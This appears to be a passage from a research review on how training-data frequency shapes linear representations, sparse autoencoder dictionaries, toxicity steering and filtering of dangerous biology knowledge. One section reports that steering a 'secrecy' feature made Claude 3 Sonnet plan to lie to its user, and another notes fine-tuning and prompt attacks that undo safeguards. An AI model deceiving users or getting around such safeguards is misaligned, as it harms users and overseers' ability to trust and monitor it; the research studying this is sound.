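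These thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation. A relation that averages 1,000 co-occurrences may contain some pairs that appear 50,000 times and many that appear 10 times, so we can't infer from the average how often a model must see a particular fact. Falling below the threshold also doesn't rule out a good map, since some relations below it had one.

The thresholds held at every stage of training. This is a little surprising, because a relation that reached 1,000 co-occurrences after 41 billion tokens was about 50 times as frequent as one that needed 2 trillion. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, by contrast, more repetitions couldn't make up for a low share of the data. But the two results concern different things, and a pattern across 24 relations may be too coarse to show an effect of rate.

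All of this evidence is correlational, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. Because of the cost, they didn't retrain a model with some pairs made rarer. Relations differ in many ways besides frequency. For example, countries and capitals have short, distinctive names, while the names of stars are often strings of letters and numbers. The same problem affects research on the consequences of linearity. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a model's hallucinations can be predicted from how linearly it represents a relation, but lists the relation's frequency in training data as a possible confounder that couldn't be measured.

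### Knowing without a linear map

Recall and linearity usually go together. One exception is that OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84 percent of the time after seeing five examples, but the linear map for this relation had a causality of only 44 percent. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average. Foods and their countries of origin showed the opposite pattern at one stage of training, with a causality of 65 percent and an accuracy of 42 percent. By the end of training, causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average.

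The star example matters for monitoring because the model clearly has the information. Either the model retrieves it nonlinearly, or this way of fitting maps misses linear structure. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether common concepts are more often represented linearly or their linear representations are just easier to find. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the fitting method. It used another kind of probe on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and detected linear structure that the averaged maps missed. It also found that the maps' performance depends heavily on settings such as $\beta$.

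Merullo and colleagues also tested eight commonsense relations, such as the one between a fruit and its colour, and the correlation between co-occurrence frequency and causality fell to 0.42. Counting co-occurrences makes less sense for these relations, because a model can learn what a historian does from a text that doesn't contain both "researching history" and "historian". Most safety-relevant concepts are more like these relations than like the one between a country and its capital. Searching for a pair of names can't show how often a text illustrates bad faith, so a threshold of a few thousand co-occurrences has no obvious counterpart for such concepts.

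### Estimating what a model has read

If frequency and linearity go together, linearity should help estimate frequencies in training data that a developer hasn't published. Merullo and colleagues tested this by fitting a regression model on OLMo-7B, whose training data frequencies they knew. The regression's inputs were measures of how well the linear map worked for each fact and the probability that the language model gave to the correct answer. They then applied it to GPT-J, treating GPT-J's training data as unknown.

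From OLMo to GPT-J, the estimated frequency was within a factor of ten of the true one for 65 percent of objects, compared with 42 percent for a regression that used only the model's probabilities and accuracy, and 31 percent for always guessing the average frequency. From GPT-J to OLMo, the figures were 49, 41 and 41 percent. Estimates of how often a subject and object co-occur were not much better than guessing the average.

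Individual estimates can be badly wrong. The regression estimated that Princess Diana's name appears 5,826 times in GPT-J's training data when it used the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but 131 times when it used the same fact about Prince Harry. The true count is 27,094. Averaging over many facts might give a rough idea of whether a model was trained on much text about a subject, but the method can't establish whether a particular document or name was in the data.

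### A weaker correlation in a newer model

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this analysis with OLMo-3-7B and 28 relations. The quality of the maps again varied widely. The map for capitals agreed with the model 87.5 percent of the time, and the one for people's fathers 7.5 percent. But the correlation between map quality and co-occurrence was only 0.46. Map quality correlated slightly more strongly with the frequency of the object (0.57) and had almost no correlation with the frequency of the subject (0.14).

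Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, counted whole documents instead of training sequences, used a different set of relations and correlated ranks, so this isn't a straightforward failure to replicate. With 28 relations, the difference between 0.46 and 0.57 could also easily be due to chance. Still, 0.82 now looks like the high end of what to expect.

They found a better predictor in the model itself. They placed each subject in the phrase "… is known for" and used a linear approximation to estimate which words the model was likely to produce next. Then they checked how highly this list ranked the model's answer to a factual question, such as a country's capital. Although the list didn't depend on the question, the answer's ranking correlated with the faithfulness of the maps at 0.74. They interpret this to mean that a relation is linear to the extent that the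 subject alone makes the model likely to produce the answer. For example, "France" is strongly associated with Paris, but few people's names are strongly associated with their fathers.

Frequency could still be part of the explanation by acting through salience, since texts that often mention Paris alongside France would presumably make "France" evoke Paris. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards salience, because Rohweder and colleagues measured it with the same kind of linear approximation as the maps, while document counts come from outside the model.

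Some of the variation between relations comes from the scoring and the number of likely answers, not from representation. The scoring considers only the first token of each answer, and the model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people whose university the test asked about. A map that outputs "University" for everyone would therefore be right for more than half of them. A map for the gender of a name can also succeed without much information, since there are only two likely answers.

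One of their smaller experiments compares facts within a relation, which removes many of these differences. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and whose capital the model names correctly. The linear map gave the right capital for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, and for five of the 13 they added, which are rarer in text. It gave Paris for the Ivory Coast and Morocco. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that a model can recall a rare fact correctly even when that fact doesn't follow the linear pattern of its common facts.

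### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the training data, which the studies of relations could not do. They wanted to know whether training a model on more toxic text gives it a clearer direction for toxicity, and whether developers can then suppress toxicity more easily.

To measure how much superposition affects a single feature, they define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

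$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If two directions have an overlap of 0.8, steering along one of them by 10 units also moves the activations 8 units along the other. The measure ignores sign, because pushing a feature down by accident is as much of a problem as pushing it up. It also ignores every overlap except the largest, so a feature that overlaps moderately with a hundred others can score better than one that overlaps strongly with a single other feature.

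They first trained a toy transformer with four-dimensional activations on sequences from three repeating patterns. Each pattern used the same four tokens and produced four distinct sequences, which makes 12 features in 4 dimensions. In the best possible arrangement, the average entanglement would be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{12 - 4}{(12 - 1) \times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

The researchers made one pattern scarcer than the others and trained ten networks on each mixture. When the pattern was scarce, its features were more entangled than the other features, which scored about 0.8. As its share of the data rose, its features' entanglement fell towards that level. So frequency affected overlap, but only within a narrow range, since entanglement can't exceed 1. Even the common features were far above the ideal of 0.43.

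### What toxic text did to the representation

The larger experiment used the architecture of Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. They kept the amount of C4 text constant so that a reduction in it couldn't explain any harm. They trained two models on each mixture.

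To measure how clearly the models represented toxicity, they trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The probes classified 8,960 short texts from the ToxiGen dataset as toxic or harmless. Their average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval) with 25 percent 4chan text than with none.

The gain is small for a very large change in the data. The interval also appears to reflect variation between heads, and two training runs per mixture are too few to show much about how the result varies from run to run. But the average may understate the practical benefit, because most heads probably have little to do with toxicity and steering uses only the best ones. The number of heads with high accuracy increased.

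In a second check, Li and colleagues listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic in the model trained on C4 alone, and about 11 in the model also trained on 4chan. The researchers didn't measure entanglement in these models. The claim that toxicity became less entangled is an inference from the toy network and from better probes, but a probe can also improve for other reasons, such as the model separating toxic from harmless text by a wider margin.

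### Exposure to toxicity and control over it

Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activations of the 30 best heads at three strengths. They had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text to see how much steering damaged the model in general.

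| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
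| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was the less toxic of the two, and steering reduced both models' general performance by the same small amount. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the 4chan model worked better than strong steering of the clean one.

The advantage is less clear on Real Toxicity Prompts once steering gets stronger. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3) at a similar loss (2.85 and 2.88). At medium and strong settings, steering also damaged the 4chan model about twice as much as the clean one. One would expect the opposite if the 4chan model's toxicity direction overlapped less with other features. This makes lower entanglement a doubtful explanation for the benefit, though the evidence isn't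 decisive because the same setting may not steer both models equally strongly.

Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10 percent 4chan text. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's level. The pattern was similar after ordinary post-training. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 26.9 with 15 percent, then rose to 29.3 with 20 percent. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, the improvement was less than two points at best.

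Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to elicit harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks on the 4chan model succeeded for 38.5 percent of 200 requests, and those on the clean model for 46 percent. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

So a developer who includes toxic text gets a model that is more toxic before steering, in exchange for better control. This is a good trade only if the steering stays on. Someone who downloads the model's weights can switch it off, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had used clean data. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the frequency of toxicity itself, because 4chan posts also differ from C4 in slang, subject matter and style, and adding them gave the model more text overall.

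### Tests with more data

The closest follow-ups used models of similar size but far more text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and scored the safety of their training data. They then gave the models ordinary post-training, including examples of refusals, followed by training on mathematics, which tends to reduce refusals. After this, the model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, while one trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8 percent.

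That broadly agrees with Li and colleagues, but other training data worked better than raw toxic text. When Maini and colleagues added rewritten versions of the less severe unsafe passages, with context explaining the harm, compliance fell to 33.6 percent. Adding examples of refusals brought it to 25.1 percent, and adding material on why the requests were harmful brought it to 20 percent. A model may be able to learn what toxicity is from text that describes it, with less practice producing it. However, these experiments measured behaviour and don't show that any direction became clearer.

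Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, did examine the representation. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Li and colleagues used. They introduced the rewritten and refusal data at the start of training, after 20 percent of it, after 60 percent, or never. The models trained without this data were trained only on safe text, and before post-training they were the least safe under ordinary sampling.

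Linear probes separated safe from harmful web text slightly better when the added data was introduced earlier in training. The improvement was larger when harmful passages contained a special warning token. This is unsurprising, because training a model to predict where warnings occur directly rewards separating the two kinds of text. Models that started earlier also saw more of the added data, so the effects of timing and amount can't be separated.

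Clearer separation didn't always mean safer behaviour. Probes worked best on models that received the data from the start, but under ordinary sampling, models that received it after 20 or 60 percent of training were safest. Starting from the beginning was best only with a decoding method that uses the warning token to discard risky continuations, so a clear direction seems to help mainly when something makes use of it.

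### When a model can recognise what it hasn't read

Rathi and Radford (2026) report an apparently contrary result in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained linear probes on these models to tell medical tokens from others. The probes did only slightly worse than probes on models trained with the medical text, and the gap closed as the models grew. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed was also easier to train to refuse medical questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

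Their explanation is that medicine has its own vocabulary. A model that has never learned about catheters can still represent "catheter" as unfamiliar, so the probe only has to separate words the model has trained on from words it hasn't. A toxic sentence, by contrast, often consists of ordinary words that appear many times in harmless contexts in the training data. To recognise it, the model needs to have learned how toxic text uses those words.

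Another of their tests supports this explanation. Probes on the filtered models struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar to the models. So removing the data left medical text easy to detect but made topics within medicine harder to tell apart. If this explanation is right, how much rarity weakens a concept's direction depends on whether the concept has its own vocabulary. Deception mostly doesn't, so in this respect it is more like toxicity than medicine.

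The experiments that changed the training data used models with at most 1.8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues tested only toxicity. They suggest testing other concepts that developers filter out of training data, and note that the best proportion of such text would have to be found by experiment for each concept.

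## Why learned feature dictionaries miss rare concepts

A linear probe detects only the concept labeled in its training examples, so it can't reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find those. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a language model's activations, without labels. The dictionary has many more entries than the layer has dimensions because superposition lets the model represent extra features. Even the largest dictionaries lack entries for many concepts the model represents, and most of the missing concepts are rare.

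### How an SAE learns its dictionary

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had released that March. The method has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector $x$ at one layer for each token.
2. The SAE's encoder calculates how active each dictionary entry is, as $f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$. Most entries come out at zero.
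3. The decoder adds up the directions $d_i$ of the active entries, each multiplied by its strength, to give a reconstruction $\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, which keeps most entries inactive. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the activity penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active entries. To find out what an entry means, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do so.

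The loss is an average over tokens, so it favours common features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out the simplest case, in which each feature is either absent or present with size 1, and features don't overlap. If the dictionary has no entry for feature $i$, the loss is 1 each time the feature appears. If it has one, the loss is only $\lambda$. An entry for a feature with frequency $p_i$ therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1 - \lambda)$, and the best dictionary with $N$ entries covers the $N$ most common features.

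This bias adds to the language model's own. In some toy networks, rare features have shorter vectors, which add less to the reconstruction error. A feature that is 100 times rarer than another and has a vector half as long contributes 1/400 as much to that error.

SAEs also learn rare features more slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that the decoder's gradient for an isolated feature is proportional to how often the feature is active. If that frequency falls in inverse proportion to rank, the slowest direction in a dictionary with 16,384 entries takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest under plain gradient descent. Many SAEs are trained with Adam, and in an idealised version of it the ratio is still at least 128. So, as in the language model itself, extra capacity can't make up for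 training that ends too soon.

### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on Sonnet's middle layer. To check whether a dictionary covered a concept, they gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five entries most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of what each entry responds to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

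When asked, Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, the researchers found entries for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

They then tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had an entry, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50 percent chance of having its own entry when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of active entries. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million active entries, because the other 65 percent were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. For that dictionary, the 50 percent threshold was therefore slightly less than one appearance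 per 12 million tokens.

By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion active entries to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, roughly 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. The SAE would also need more text. If it needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the amount of text required grows in proportion to the number of features it should learn.

The simple allocation model may explain the rule. If the $n$th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/n$, as is roughly true of words, then the rarest concept in a dictionary that covers the $N$ most common concepts has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues mention this explanation only as speculation.

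The study can't show whether the SAE or Sonnet is responsible for the missing entries, because the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's and the same concepts were rare in both. The reconstruction may also still contain a concept that has no entry of its own, since several entries can express it together. For instance, an entry for large cities that aren't capitals and an entry for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

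The counts are also rough. A search by name counts every use of "lead" as a mention of the metal. An entry for a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would usually not activate in a sample of 10 million, so it would look dead even if it worked perfectly.

### Entries related to deception

The largest dictionary had entries for influence and manipulation, for coups and treacherous turns, and for biding one's time while hiding one's strength, while the smallest had one for secrecy. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy entry at five times its highest observed activity, Sonnet wrote a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test, a user told Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do but normally claims to have done. Turning up an entry for internal conflict made Sonnet repeat the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Turning up an entry for openness and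 honesty also produced an accurate answer.

The researchers caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and that they haven't shown any of the entries to be useful for safety. They also don't find the entries surprising, since Sonnet's training data must have included many stories about people betraying each other.

The texts that most activate the "treacherous turns" entry include a company takeover that ends in a bait-and-switch and websites that add advertisements once they dominate a market. These are examples of betrayal in general, a fairly common subject. An AI assistant deceiving its user is a much narrower concept, and the SAEs' training text contained no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users. The entries that Templeton and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary would have a separate entry for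 Sonnet's own deception. The researchers think it quite likely that their dictionaries are "orders of magnitude short" of covering all the model's features.

### Common features that absorb many entries

Features that vary continuously, like the circle on which language models place the months, can use more than the one entry per feature assumed in the simplest allocation model. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that extra entries kept lowering the loss a little, because each could cover a shorter arc and fire less often. The loss levelled off only after dozens of entries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares such entries to neurons in the brain, each of which responds to a limited range of values.

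To see what this does to rare features, let the loss on a feature with $n$ entries fall as $n^{-\beta}$, and let the frequency of the $i$th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best allocation puts each new entry wherever it reduces the average loss most. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the benefit of extra entries for a common feature fades quickly, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of entries. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number found grows only as

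$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many entries finds only about 5.4 times as many features. A single continuous feature can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was continuous, and a dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

Nobody knows whether this happens in real SAEs, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. But when Michaud and colleagues varied the points' distance from the centre as well as their direction, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs didn't keep adding entries. If features in language models vary in strength like this, continuous features may do little harm.

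Entries can concentrate on common features even without continuous structure. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained an SAE with only 80 entries on artificial data with 800 features, divided into ten groups of 80, some much more common than others. The number of entries for a group grew as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common received about 2.6 times as many. This is less extreme than the simplest model, which would give all 80 entries to the most common group. The result fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that a feature's chance of getting an entry declines gradually with rarity instead of dropping suddenly to zero.

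Good average reconstruction can hide these gaps. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features, in which one type of SAE explained 89 percent of the variance. Yet the average similarity between the true features and their closest dictionary entries was only 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Rare features change from run to run

Two SAEs that start from different random parameters can learn different dictionaries from the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 percent of the features were shared across runs of an SAE with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B.

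Song and colleagues showed that the agreement depends on frequency. They trained SAEs several times on Pythia-160M, a small language model, paired up the entries from different runs, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair:

| Times active per million tokens | Number of entries | Average similarity between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
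| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

On average, an entry for a rare concept is less likely to reappear in a second training run than one for a common concept. The rarest group is small, however, and varied widely (standard deviation 0.28), so some rare entries reappeared almost unchanged.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to study unstable entries, which reappear in almost no other run. These entries were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for those that reappeared in nearly all runs. Many responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Masking unstable entries barely affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers masked four times as many of them as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency.

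Unstable entries for rare concepts may still be important. The test measured average effects, and an entry active on 0.18 percent of tokens, or about one in 550, fires far more often than an entry for an obscure weapon would. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries in one run collectively covered much the same region of activation space as those in another. Their explanation is that runs often divide this region differently. If so, a concept that has its own entry in one run may be spread over several entries in another.

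Rarity doesn't worsen every fault of SAEs. In feature absorption, a general entry fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, an entry for words beginning with S might not fire on "snake". *C²R* (2026) reports that entries for rare letters such as Q, J and X showed no more absorption than those for common letters, though 26 letters is a small sample.

### Specialised dictionaries

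The most direct remedy is to make the concept more common in the SAE's training text. Suppose a medical concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text, and only in the 1 percent of that text that is medical. It then appears once in 10 million tokens of medical text. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, an SAE trained only on medical text would need about 10 million active entries to learn the concept, instead of a billion.

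Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with a general dictionary of 16,384 entries for the model Gemma 2B. They used a sample of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text, then trained the dictionary further on those tokens. The specialised dictionary represented a much larger share of rare physics tokens than one trained further on all the web text.

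They also tried replacing the average loss with a tilted loss, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss with $t = 2$ is about 4.3. Muhamed and colleagues found that tilting helped the SAE detect more rare concepts but made control over each one less precise.

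Specialised SAEs were tested on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. Using them to remove gender information from the classifier raised its accuracy on the worst-served group by 12.5 percent. But gender is hardly a rare concept in biographies, so this result is better evidence that matching an SAE to its task helps than that specialised SAEs capture rare concepts.

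O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 exam questions and similar examples. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance in Gemma 2's activations than general SAEs of the same size, and had entries for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. Some of the gain may come from the uniform format the researchers gave the examples, which leaves less variety for the dictionary to cover.

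These experiments help answer the question that the study of Sonnet left open, because they changed the SAE's training text but not the language model. Entries for rarer concepts still appeared, so in these cases the information was already in the model and the general dictionary had missed it.

Not every concept has its own domain of text, as physics and medicine do. Lying, for example, occurs in every kind of text. Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, instead rescales each update so that, under idealised assumptions, rare and common features are learned equally fast. On artificial data with 16,384 features, it detected the rarest quarter of features better than the standard SAEs they tested. The dictionaries had as many entries as there were features, so a shortage of entries can't explain the difference.

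On Gemma 2 2B, a single BeFOND entry identified concepts with 78.9 percent accuracy at the largest dictionary size, compared with 77.4 percent for the best standard SAE trained on the same amount of text. The gain is small, and the language-model tests didn't examine rare concepts separately. BeFOND also changes how the SAE determines which entries are active, so faster learning of rare features may not fully explain the gain. BeFOND takes more computation than a standard SAE.

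Enlarging the dictionary also has drawbacks. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAEs for image models on pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped. Larger dictionaries matched human labels better, but the matching entries often responded less reliably when the attribute changed. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the dictionaries from several runs and kept the features that reappeared most often. The resulting SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well. But selecting for stability probably removes rare concepts, since their entries are the least stable.

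### What a missing entry says about the model

A concept can be easy to read from a model's activations even if no dictionary entry matches it. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a test of this for harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the activations detected it almost perfectly, even when the requests used new tricks to get around the model's safeguards. A probe that used only one entry from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) couldn't fit even its training examples. Combining about 20 entries worked on familiar requests but did worse on the new tricks, and training the SAE further on conversations helped only partly.

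Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general reason for results like these. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe on the SAE's entries is at a disadvantage. They argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that researchers can't name in advance. But the bias towards common features does the most damage in that use, because researchers who don't know what to look for won't notice that a concept is missing.

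How much we can infer from a missing dictionary entry depends on how common the concept was in the SAE's training text. If the concept was well below the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of getting an entry, we would expect no entry whether or not the model represents it. If it was far above that frequency and several runs still produced no entry, this is some evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept along a single direction in that layer. The model could still represent it through a combination of entries, in another layer, or in a form that an SAE can't capture.

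A dictionary trained on text that never mentions a topic would have no entry for that topic, however much the model knew about it. The missing entry is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the concept altogether. That evidence has to come from other tests, such as probes and direct questions.

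## What happens when dangerous knowledge is made rare in training data

Developers can filter training data to make a subject rare. If they also train a second model on the unfiltered text, they can compare the two models to see how removing most of the text on that subject affects a related capability.

### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens included extra scientific papers and exercises.

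The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the dangerous topics. The second runs a small classifier on any document with at least two of these terms to determine whether to remove it. The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document the first stage flags. The weak version does the same for the first 500 billion tokens but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion.

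Even the classifier removed a lot of harmless text, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short. In a labelled test set, the list flagged 98 percent of the relevant papers. If it worked as well on web text, which the researchers didn't measure, it made the topic about 50 times rarer.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original set, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options.

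| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents removed, first 500 billion tokens | 0 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, last 50 billion tokens | 0 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Dangerous topics, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Dangerous topics, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

On the second test, the filtered models scored at about chance. They stayed 9 or 10 points above chance on the first, but part of that score may not depend on knowing any facts. When the researchers trained a filtered model on papers they had rewritten to be false, its scores often rose, perhaps because it got better at exploiting the remaining shortcuts. The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge, so filtering could lower the scores only so far.

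General abilities hardly changed. The differences in the last row are small enough to be noise, since each column describes a single model.

### Putting the facts back

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and use facts supplied in the prompt. This matters most for models that can search the web, although the researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model.

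Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Restoring the knowledge through fine-tuning alone was much harder. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens from papers on the dangerous topics, more than ten times as long as models that relied on post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, didn't restore the knowledge at all.

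This is still cheap in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would cost about 50 dollars in computing time. Finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the public dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than 200,000 dollars to make.

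### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is a coarse way to filter training data. In the web text that Rathi and Radford used for their medical experiments, only about 23 percent of documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents that their classifier flagged as medical, only half the tokens were medical.

They therefore filtered tokens. They labelled examples using the medical entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, then trained a small classifier on those labels to process the whole dataset. They tried masking, which lets the model read medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them, and removal, which also replaces each medical token with a special marker so the model never sees it.

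Both made the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, score near chance on two medical exams. One model trained with masking blamed botulism on bullying, peer pressure and social media. With removal, the largest model did no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. For document filtering the factor was about 30. (The 7,000 seems to involve some extrapolation, because the largest models used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest.)

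This factor grew with model size, which is surprising if larger models can store rarer facts, as Gu and colleagues found. But the two results are compatible. Suppose the loss on medical text falls with compute $C$ as $AC^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and as $A'C^{-\alpha'}$ with it. An unfiltered model then matches a filtered one using less compute by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{A'}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\alpha'/\alpha}$$

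This grows with $C$ whenever $\alpha'$ is smaller than $\alpha$, as Rathi and Radford observed. Filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as $C$ increases, although their own loss on medical text keeps decreasing.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predictions and measurements rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Because the filtered models still improved with size, a developer assessing whether a large one is dangerous should test what it can do, not only how far it lags behind an unfiltered model.

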